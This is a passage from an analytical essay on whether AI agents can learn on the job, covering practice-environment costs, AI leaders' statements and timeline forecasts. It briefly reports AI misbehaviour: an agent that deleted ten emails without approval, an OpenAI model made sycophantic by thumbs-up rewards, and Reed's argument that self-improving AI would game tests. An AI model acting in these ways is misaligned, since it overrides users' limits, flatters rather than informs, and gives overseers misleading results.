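
Three of the clerk's 28 duties refer explicitly to company policies or established procedures, such as coding documents the way the company wants. If a firm needed its own practice tasks for those three duties, 100 tasks for each would cost $780,000 at the lower price, including $720,000 for computing. A firm with one clerk would spend more than fifteen years of her pay to automate about a tenth of her duties, while a firm with a hundred clerks would spend less than two months of their combined pay. If 100,000 firms each needed their own tasks, the total cost would be $78 billion, nearly as much as all the clerks in the country earn in a year.

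Patel's example of the biologist and her slides relies on this arithmetic, but the arithmetic exaggerates the difficulty for many procedures. To write a grader, someone at the firm has to know the right answer. If they can also state the rule that produces it, they can put the rule in a notes file and skip the training. Custom environments are worth considering only when people can recognise good work but can't explain it, or when the model keeps misapplying a written rule.

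Prices may also fall. Mechanize reports in its description of working there that AI already automates part of making a task. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* describes agents that produced fast versions of environments for under $10 of computing each, work that used to take engineers months. However, some of those were direct translations of existing environments, so the agents had an original to check against, which they would not have for a firm's unwritten habits. If the full cost of a task fell from $2,600 to $100, the one-clerk firm would pay $30,000, or about seven months of her wages, which might be worthwhile if its procedures rarely changed.

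### More skills or faster learning

How many tasks a model needs depends largely on whether practice in one environment helps in another. Practice could give the model a better start on an unfamiliar job, or it could help the model learn that job faster. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one in 10 environments and one in 1,000, none of which involves insurance claims. Each copy then handles claims for a month and keeps notes. If the narrowly trained copy goes from 30% of claims right to 40%, and the broadly trained copy goes from 50% to 60%, the extra variety gave the second copy only a better start. If the second copy instead goes from 50% to 80%, the variety also made it a faster learner. Mechanize's founders predict the second result when they write that richer environments will lead to "the same kind of online learning that humans can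 do".

Newer models seem to learn faster. Their scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, rose from under 1% to about 100% in eight months, and by October 2026 several of them were improving at *Earthborne Rangers* with practice. Some of this probably comes from RL. Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so the gains between them must have come mostly from later training. But developers changed their training methods and harnesses as well as their environments, and they rarely disclose what a model practised on, so these results can't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of environments.

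Other evidence suggests that practice helps mainly with similar work. Erdil and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that models trained with RL tended to do well on the narrow tasks they practised and generalise poorly beyond them, but blamed a lack of varied data. A founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, found that the benefits of synthetic environments for computer use depend on how much behaviour each one simulates and whether it targets the interactions an agent fails. If environments mostly repair particular weaknesses, adding more of them will help only as long as developers know what the weaknesses are, and they are least likely to know about the mistakes an agent makes at one particular firm.

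Training on many environments may make models learn somewhat faster, with steady rather than sudden gains. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks AI companies are unlikely to see a big jump in ability when they replace poor environments with good ones.

### From practice to real work

Patel had earlier dismissed advance training as pointless, but in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) he credits it with producing agents that can make sense of an unfamiliar problem, try different approaches and recover from setbacks. An agent that can't do this won't last long enough in a real job to learn from it. So practice environments may be a step towards on-the-job learning as well as a substitute for it.

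He still thinks practice environments can't cover work that nobody can repeat under the same conditions. A lawyer can't argue the same case 64 times before the same jury, and a candidate who wins an election after a year of campaigning doesn't find out which decision won it. He also thinks it is wasteful that 30–50% of an AI company's computing goes to serving users while the model learns almost nothing from them. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets endless case studies but is never allowed to take an internship.

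*I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* responds to Patel's companion essay on data. It accepts that training is hugely inefficient, with a thousand attempts per task to learn one skill, but objects that this measures "the wrong loop". Patel summarizes the optimists' case similarly, saying they care most about how efficiently the finished model learns within a session. He grants that models are improving at this, but doubts that a context window can hold everything an agent learns over years of work.

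His preferred solution is on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model to behave as it would if it still had a long session in its context. Suppose that after a week with the accounts clerk, an agent is 95% likely to include the purchase order number when it drafts the hospital's next invoice, but only 10% likely without that week in its context. Training raises the 10% towards 95%, with feedback on every word and no need for a grader. It also copies whatever the agent got wrong that week. In the July tests, a form of self-distillation was the best method for accumulating skills, though it did badly with changed facts.

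Patel suggests the user could prevent this by giving the week's work a thumbs up or thumbs down. But Douglas had warned him a year earlier that a thumbs up can be a terrible reward, citing an OpenAI model that became sycophantic. Douglas sometimes closes Claude's suggestion when it is 90% right and finishes the job by hand, which a training system could easily wrongly count as a rejection.

Patel's more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming, is that the model would build its own practice environments from what it has seen at a firm. This would save the firm the $60,000 that 300 hand-made tasks cost at the lower price, though it would still have to pay for the computing. A model could probably copy the clerk's accounting software quite accurately, since it can check the copy against the original. But it would have to guess why the hospital pays late, and that guess would affect what it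 practised. If it guessed that the hospital was short of money, for example, it would practise offering discounts.

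## What AI leaders have said, 2024 to 2026

Patel tried to infer what AI companies believe about on-the-job learning from the practice environments they buy. The companies' leaders have also said what they believe, mostly in interviews and at product launches. These leaders know about unreleased work, so their statements are worth reading, but they also have products to sell and investors to reassure. They don't all mean the same thing by "continual learning".

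### Leaders who say something is missing

Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, told Big Technology that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, such as continual learning, better memory and more efficient context windows. *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a Chinese summary of two interviews he gave in May 2026, reports that he put the odds of needing such breakthroughs at 50/50.

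Hassabis, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the hippocampus, compares what models lack to the way the brain replays experiences during sleep to consolidate them. He regards very long context windows as a stopgap, since a million tokens holds only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 24 million tokens, and six months in a job takes about 3 billion. The 100-million-token window that Patel asked Amodei about would hold only four such days. Text takes far fewer tokens, so whether a longer window could substitute for learning depends partly on how much of a job an agent has to watch instead of read.

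Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in November 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to Transformer. Karpathy expected a major update to the algorithms behind language models and thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers from solving continual learning. His estimate doesn't give a timeline, because nobody knows how long those papers would take.

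*梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (elsewhere, 2026) collects remarks to investors attributed to Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that develops AI models. In them, he says AI lacks continual learning, not taste or intuition. People keep what they learn, whereas an AI needs the full context for the same task, which he thought almost impossible to supply. He concludes that AI can't replace employees. Patel makes the same argument. Liang added that nobody had found a good method for continual learning yet, because learning is made up of many things.

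*梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that he expected agents to come first, then continual learning, then models that develop their own successors, and then robots. The optimists whom Patel criticised expect an automated researcher to come before continual learning and discover how to achieve it. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that frozen models can at least speed up this research, but not that they could finish it alone.

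An institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the record of the meeting to 李 and 温, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). The version in 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) came from speech-recognition software, doesn't distinguish the speakers and may contain errors. If the remarks are genuine, they deserve more weight than most, because telling investors that AI can't replace employees makes it harder to sell.

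Hassabis, Sutskever and Liang compete with each other, which makes their agreement more informative. But each runs a research organisation, which looks more valuable if the remaining problem requires research.

### Amodei's case for doing without it

In August 2025 Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, according to Transformer. By February 2026 he doubted that it was necessary. He told Patel that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, and would at least get most of the way there. His forecast for AGI therefore depends less on continual learning than Hassabis's does. He also saw a "good chance" that Anthropic would solve continual learning within a year or two.

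He was about 90% confident of getting the country of geniuses within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt concerned disasters such as an invasion of Taiwan. The other half concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. The second doubt is more relevant to learning at work than he acknowledged, because an agent has to verify its results to learn from them.

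That same month, in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei gave a reason not to build continual learning into AI. He said that millions of copies of a frozen model may meet a huge variety of situations, but they are all in effect the same person, so their alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their developers intended) stays constant. Agents that learned on the job would bring new alignment problems, so he suggested that one way to make AI safe might be not to let it learn continually. He was sceptical of international agreements to avoid particular technical paths, but thought one against continual learning was at least not hopeless from the start.

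*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a talk at a conference on lifelong learning, argues that many existing methods for training and evaluating models assume a single, fixed base model and so don't suit models that change.

Fixed weights give less protection than Amodei's comparison suggests, though. The agent that deleted ten emails without approval had the same weights before and after a compaction removed its instructions. An agent with six months of notes could also behave quite differently from a fresh copy. A developer can still test a frozen model, wipe its notes and return to the version it tested. Giving up continual learning would preserve that option, but a company that did so alone might lose customers to one that didn't, and Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning.

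### OpenAI and the "AGI era"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Elsewhere in the briefing he used softer wording, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

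Brockman's position had shifted since earlier in the year, when he put progress towards AGI at 80%, according to techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026). He also said then that models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world". Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*.

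A president's praise for a new product at its launch is weak evidence. The remarks that Axios quotes also bear on learning on the job only indirectly, since none of them mentions it. If Astra is AGI, AGI doesn't require a model whose weights keep changing, and the second of the three bottleneck claims is false.

Whether Astra is AGI depends on the definition. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Continual learning was never necessary for AGI by that standard. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to learn better after reading far less, and Astra falls well short of that. Neither definition depends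 on whether an employer could give Astra the clerk's job.

### One phrase, several meanings

In late 2025 Patel asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to imagine copies of one model working throughout the economy, learning every job and pooling what they learned. Nadella agreed that if a single model dominated, saw all the data and never stopped learning, it would be "game set match". But he didn't expect that. He said companies already used several coding models, much as they use several kinds of database. He thought continual learning would give a widely used model some advantage, which he called "data liquidity", but not in every industry and region at once.

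That answer suits Microsoft, which rents out computing for many companies' models. Patel's scenario also has a practical problem that Nadella didn't raise. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on business customers' data by default, so a pooled model would miss much of what happens in the workplaces it was meant to learn from.

Others use the term for nearly the opposite arrangement. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram describe putting one team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that it knows the company the way an employee of several years does. They imagine everyone having their own model that is always training. Nadella has since described something closer to this. He says in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that Microsoft wants to license models that businesses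 can "continuously hill-climb", meaning each business keeps improving its own copy.

Yann LeCun, a long-standing critic of relying on language models, has worked on adaptation over much shorter periods. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a system that LeCun and three colleagues developed for robots that encounter something new, such as an object lighter than expected. The robot's world model adapts to the mismatch during planning. That would help a robot handle an unfamiliar box, but it is far from being able to remember how boxes should be stacked in a particular warehouse.

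Sutton objects to the phrase "continual learning." "It's just learning," he told Sequoia Capital, arguing that before the AI boom nobody would have thought of learning as something that stops. He estimates that language models cover roughly a quarter of intelligence, and his company, Oak Lab, is trying to build the rest.

These differences affect what would count as a solution. Amodei named longer context windows as one way to achieve continual learning. If Anthropic released a model with a 100-million-token window, he could reasonably say his forecast had come true, and Sutton could reasonably object that the model still didn't learn. Hassabis wants consolidation as well as storage, but *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* notes that he sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" interchangeably.

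### Forecasts that have come due

The table lists the main statements in order. A dash means that the remark has no date by which anyone could check it.

| Speaker | Date | Position | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | August 2025 | Less difficult than it seems | None | — |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Algorithms need a major update | Three to five big papers away | — |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A major bottleneck | Not solved within a few years | — |
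| Nadella | Late 2025 | Decisive only if one model sees everything | No single model will | — |
| Sholto Douglas | By January 2026 | Close to a solution | Solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | December 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Perhaps unnecessary | Good chance of a solution in a year or two | February 2027 to February 2028 |
| Liang (attributed) | May 2026 | Needed to replace employees | The next step after agents | — |
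| Hassabis | May 2026 | One of three unsolved problems | Even odds that AGI needs one or two breakthroughs | — |
| Brockman | September 2026 | The AGI era has begun | Already here | — |
| Sutton | 2026 | All learning is continual | None | — |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI needs every human cognitive ability | AGI in two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Only Douglas's forecast has a deadline this year, and as of early December it looks likely to fail on an ordinary reading. Some agents have started to improve with practice, but most released models still store what they learn in notes. Douglas could reply that notes have become satisfying enough, and nobody can prove him wrong because he didn't say what would satisfy him. Chollet, by contrast, named a benchmark and a date, so anyone could see that he was off by about six months.

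Some people wondered at the time whether Anthropic's researchers knew something others didn't. Perhaps they did, but six months after Amodei mentioned his evidence, he still described continual learning as something the company was working on. He and Douglas both work at Anthropic and presumably saw mostly the same evidence, so their optimism should count as closer to one opinion than two.

Amodei has a reasonable record on other forecasts about what models can do. In 2023 he told Patel that within three years it would be hard to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agrees that this came true, but he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it didn't. In 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic and some of its customers, but that people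 wrongly took him to mean that firms would need 90% fewer engineers. Someone who had used these forecasts to predict employment would have been badly wrong, and a correct forecast about continual learning could mislead in the same way.

Dario Amodei's best-known forecast is still unresolved. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guessed that "powerful AI", which he also describes as a "country of geniuses", could arrive in 2026 or perhaps 2027. He has since said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two, which would extend the forecast to 2029.

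Hassabis has changed his mind the most. In an earlier interview, summarised in TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he expected AGI in five to ten years. According to 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he said in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years, then forecast three to five years in June and two to three in October. Between June and October, the middle of his range moved from mid-2030 to spring 2029. Because his definition of AGI includes every human cognitive ability, he must now expect continual learning by then too. But 澎湃新闻 links the change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs, and mentions no advance in continual learning. His shorter forecast may therefore reflect general confidence more than progress on continual learning.

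Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy far more computing if he expected a "country of geniuses" so soon. Amodei answered that the technology might arrive in a year or two but the revenue could take up to five years more, though he doubted it would take that long. If Anthropic committed to a trillion dollars a year of computing and its growth came a year late, he said, it would go bankrupt. Anthropic's cautious budget therefore doesn't show whether Amodei privately doubts his forecast, since someone who believed it would also budget cautiously if he knew how long large companies take to approve new software.

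## How timeline forecasts treat on-the-job learning

Independent forecasters often publish probabilities and reasoning along with their dates, so readers can see what they assume about on-the-job learning. Some treat it as a separate requirement that AI has to meet even if it can do everything else. Others expect it to improve along with AI's general abilities, or to be solved by automated AI researchers. Because of these assumptions, two forecasters who agree about how good current models are can give dates years apart.

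### Patel's two dates

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. It would have to track down receipts on various websites, email people for missing invoices and file the form. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. After six months as his video editor, it would have to understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

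He expected AI to be able to learn on the job about four years after it could do a week of complicated office work. He based both dates on loose analogies. He thought computer use was where language had been at the time of GPT-2, which came out four years before GPT-4. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models, but GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, and he thought another seven years was long enough for someone to find a way.

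Patel also thought that the chance of a breakthrough in any one year would fall after 2030. Developers had been increasing training compute more than fourfold a year, which they can't keep doing, so later progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms. He saw an even chance of success by 2032, but success could come much later if that date passed. He thought the world might look fairly normal into the 2040s.

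In December 2025 Patel predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that a human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years, which points to 2031 at the earliest. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. A superintelligence could presumably learn on the job, so his date for on-the-job learning must have moved earlier by about two years.

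### What a separate gate does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that by 2030 AI will have all the other abilities it needs for most white-collar work, and a 35% chance that it will be able to learn on the job. If the work requires both, and the two are independent, the chance of having both is 0.70 × 0.35, or 24.5%. They probably aren't independent, since faster progress in AI research should make each more likely. The chance of both is therefore probably higher than 24.5%, but it can't exceed 35%, the chance of on-the-job learning alone. If the work doesn't require learning on the job, the chance that AI will have the abilities it needs is 70%.

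Forecasters who agree on both figures can therefore differ by 45.5 points because they disagree about whether learning is necessary. For someone who thinks it is necessary, assuming that the two abilities are linked rather than independent adds at most 10.5 points. Someone who thinks learning is equally likely to be necessary or unnecessary would forecast about 47% if the abilities are independent and 52.5% if they are linked as closely as possible.

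Expecting automated researchers to solve on-the-job learning means raising the 35% estimate for it. If AI with all the other abilities has a 70% chance of arriving, and would then have a 90% chance of solving on-the-job learning by 2030, the chance of both is 0.70 × 0.90, or 63%. The chance of on-the-job learning must therefore be at least 63%.

Forecasters who see continual learning as a bottleneck don't necessarily expect AGI to come late. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* treats the missing link between context and weights as the main obstacle, but argues that recent research may have brought a solution close, in which case AGI could come sooner than most people expect.

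### Extrapolating from longer tasks

Forecasts of AI's general progress often use METR's time horizon. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, down from 185 days in 2024 and a longer-run average of 210.

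Progress has tended to be faster than these trends predicted. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier.

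Six months in a full-time job is about 1,000 hours of work, or 6.4 doublings from 12 hours. At 135 days per doubling, a model would reach 1,000 hours in mid-2028, and at 210 days in autumn 2029. The 12-hour starting point is very uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Across that range, the 135-day doubling time gives dates from mid-2027 to late 2028.

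I would be more worried about what the 1,000 hours refer to, if the accounts clerk is the person to be replaced.

An office worker may handle thousands of invoices in six months, spending a few minutes on each. A model with a time horizon of one hour might manage any of them, but its time horizon doesn't indicate whether it would do the last one better than the first. Someone who spends six months on a single project has to learn along the way, so the time horizon measure probably covers learning within a project. It misses learning across the small tasks that make up much of office work.

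The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has found other problems with the measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They couldn't say what time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and also use revenue. They subtract 1 from the speed-up multiplier and estimate how fast the remainder doubles. If AI makes engineers three times as fast, the remainder is 2. After one doubling it is 4, so engineers are five times as fast.

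Both measures partly reflect learning, because an agent that repeats its mistakes saves engineers less time and customers will pay less for it. But the speed-up is measured in programming, where the codebase already stores much of what a newcomer needs to know. A forecast based on the speed-up could therefore be accurate for programmers but years too early for workers such as video editors.

*Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good* argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. On-the-job learning would then keep improving as models get better at using context and memories, without any breakthrough. This is a reason to treat it as part of the general trend.

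### Letting automated researchers solve it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might develop from 2025 to superintelligence. In Kokotajlo's summary of how the scenario handles learning, the leading company fine-tunes its model on new data every week and later every day, and more and more of the data comes from real jobs. This is a clumsy solution in early 2027, and something more elegant replaces it by the middle of the year. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving were somewhat later.

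Updating a model frequently has turned out to be easier than getting it to learn on the job. The Cursor team has updated Composer several times a day, but Composer still doesn't learn any particular firm's habits.

Replying to Patel's June essay, Kokotajlo wrote that on-the-job learning was their only serious disagreement. He expected that an AI would code better than any human by early 2028, which he thought roughly matched Patel's date for AI that can do taxes. But he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's date. He argued that AI research would speed up once AI could do the coding, and again once it could do all the research, so a discovery that seems likely to come in 2032 would instead come by the end of 2028.

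If Patel was right that on-the-job learning needed about four more years of research at the ordinary pace, the work would take about two years at twice that pace and under ten months at five times that pace.

METR's study of Anthropic gave the first detailed estimate of the actual speed-up, and it led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's doubling of Anthropic's pace, attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and conclude that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7.) In November they made two forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development much:

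- A "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- There is a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The second forecast also implicitly covers on-the-job learning, because an AI that can do all white-collar work must be able to learn on the job wherever the work requires it. But none of the trends behind the forecast measures this ability. They include AI's skill at choosing research directions, which points to the summer or early autumn of 2027; staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, which point to mid-2028; and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, which points to late 2027.

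These methods agree fairly well, but several rely on data from Anthropic, so they aren't independent. Lifland and colleagues also ran their own model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a date of early 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Their earliest date therefore comes from a small share of the runs of a model whose recent forecast was badly wrong, and they say they haven't settled why.

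METR's estimate could be wrong. Lorica notes that the acceleration falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. If 80% of the lower figure came from AI, the AI speed-up would be only about 1.3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

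The group's dates have also moved both later and earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to 75% in July. By November they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The date by which Kokotajlo gives even odds of automated coding moved to late 2029 and then back to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters should update on evidence, but anyone planning around one of these dates should expect it to change again.

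### Why faster researchers might still have to wait

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Capabilities depend on both better methods and more computing. If computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods in turn depend on researchers' work and computing for experiments. If those matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra's rough guess is 10 times, because ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

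The same arithmetic could weaken Kokotajlo's argument. To find out whether an agent still improves after six months at a real firm, a company has to wait six months, however fast its researchers think. Four such trials in a row would take two years. Simulated jobs would be quicker, but they would have to be realistic enough for the results to apply to real jobs.

Greenblatt agrees with Kokotajlo about the order of events. In his reply to Patel, he thought AI companies would probably automate all AI research before AI could learn on the job from as little experience as the best people need. Companies could compensate for slow learning by building many practice environments, using a lot of compute where feedback is scarce, and teaching a skill once for use by many copies. If so, slow learning wouldn't prevent AI from doing the research that might fix it. But Greenblatt's median for dramatic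 effects from AI was then around 2032, and accepting this order of events doesn't require accepting Kokotajlo's dates.

Patel doubts that an AI system that can't learn as a child does could discover how to learn that way. AlphaProof shows that such systems can solve very hard problems, but proofs are easy to check, unlike learning methods for messy jobs.

### The Goodhart singularity

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the fullest argument that automated research won't be enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks an AI improving itself in a data centre would keep improving at tests while appearing to approach superintelligence.

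Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for it. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other work, the internet contains only descriptions and advice, and training on those is like training a chess program on commentary without any games. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to its present level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He believes most occupations are now in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

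Better sample efficiency won't help if there is nothing to learn from. Reed thinks simulation wouldn't help either, because researchers can't tell whether a simulated task teaches the right thing unless they can compare it with the real one. He cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the programming solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a product that no one has offered them.

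Reed also doubts that automated researchers could tell a good method of continual learning from a bad one without testing it on a varied set of real problems. This is his answer to the objection that they could invent an excellent method first and then deploy it across the economy.

This last step is the weakest. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between a trained network, which usually transfers badly to new work, and the algorithm that trained it, which usually transfers well. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both. Transformers, designed for text, also work for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. Researchers could develop a learning algorithm on mathematics and programming, then test it on video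 games, accounting software and badly designed government systems. If it worked on all of those, it would probably work in an office.

This reply does not refute Reed's other points, because even an excellent learner needs something to learn from. Forethought accepts that AI would start out without data on most real jobs, but thinks companies could collect it quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to study. To learn a skill specific to one role, the AI would have to shadow the person in that role, as an apprentice does. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion in AI research.

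Both arguments therefore expect a period of learning in real workplaces after AI research is automated, but they disagree about its length. People take about six months to become good video editors, so an AI that learned as efficiently as they do could become one in about the same time. It would need longer only where access to the workplace is slow, or where people themselves need years. For example, the clerk who wanted to know whether late payers respond better to calls than to emails needed about two years of records, and a better learning algorithm would not have produced those records any faster.

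Getting access to firms' data could cause a serious delay. Many firms' data distinguishes them from their competitors, and they won't want to train a model that those competitors can use. Forethought expects deals in which only the firm can use a model trained on its data, though it concedes that managers, employees and the law could all be obstacles.

### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasters who tend to expect slower progress have had a poor record lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

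This is a reason to move dates forward, but a weaker one for on-the-job learning than for test scores. In December 2025 Patel observed that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists had predicted, but their usefulness was growing only at the rate pessimists had predicted. He said that in 2020 he would have expected a model like Gemini 3 to be able to automate half of knowledge work.

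### What a breakthrough would change

An AI that could learn on the job would have an advantage that no person has, because copies of a model can share what they learn. Patel thinks an AI that combined the lessons of every job could soon become superintelligent in practice, even without better algorithms. He later described the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents might do jobs and send their experience back to a central model, which would train on all of it in batches.

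Each extra copy would add less than the one before. Suppose a useful problem has a one-in-1,000 chance of coming up for any given copy in a month. With 1,000 copies, the chance that at least one meets it is 63%. With 2,000 it is 86%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. For a one-in-a-million problem, the same numbers of copies give chances of 0.1%, 0.2% and 1%. Adding copies therefore soon stops helping with common problems, but meeting the rarest ones takes a very large number of copies. Patel doubts that a consultant's work contains enough rare problems for the millionth copy to matter, though work in medicine or engineering might.

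Sharing also helps only with lessons that are useful elsewhere. The hospital's rule about purchase orders is useless to a firm that doesn't sell to the hospital. Forethought expects firms to insist on models that work only for them, which would protect their secrets but lose most of the benefit of pooling.

Greenblatt adds that learning efficiently might take a great deal of computing, which would slow everything down. Suppose turning one day's experience into lasting skill costs $1,000 of computing. If 1,000 copies use the result, each copy's share is $1. If only one firm can use it, that firm pays the full $1,000, about five times what its accounts clerk earns in a day. At such prices, AI would learn what whole professions have in common long before it learned how particular small firms work.

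Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually, like in-context learning, which developers are still improving years after GPT-3. He thinks a company will release a limited early version, and competitors will work out how it was done and catch up within months, which would keep the first company from pulling far ahead. Agents began to improve at *Earthborne Rangers* during 2026, which fits his forecast.

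Its economic effects could still be sudden. An agent that learns almost well enough needs someone to check all its work, so it may save an employer little. Once nobody has to check its work, the employer saves the whole salary. A steady improvement in learning could therefore produce a jump in the number of jobs AI can take. Patel expects a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once developers solve continual learning.

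### Results that would move the forecasts

The table lists results that should change the mind of someone who holds each view.

| View | Would bring the date forward | Would push it back |
|---|---|---|
| Learning is a separate gate, with even odds by 2032 (Patel in 2025) | An agent matches a human editor after six months, in a blind comparison | Agents in 2028 still repeat mistakes that people have corrected many times |
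| Learning is part of the general trend | Models with longer time horizons also gain more from practice in unfamiliar jobs | Models finish month-long projects but don't improve over thousands of short tasks |
| Notes and context are enough | An agent with frozen weights holds a post for a year and keeps improving | Agents stop improving after a few weeks while their notes keep growing |
| Automated research will solve it (Kokotajlo) | AI invents a training method as good as a human one it hasn't seen | AI does all of a company's research for a year without solving it |
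| Most skills need real practice (Reed) | A model with no data from an industry does as well as experienced staff there | Each new industry takes months of real work before models become useful |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts can be checked first, at the end of 2027. If AI can't do all white-collar work by then, that will be weak evidence against the group's forecasts, because it gave that outcome a 35–65% chance. Its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher is a better test, because all of its forecasters think one will probably arrive in 2027, and Kokotajlo's case for an early solution to on-the-job learning depends on that forecast.
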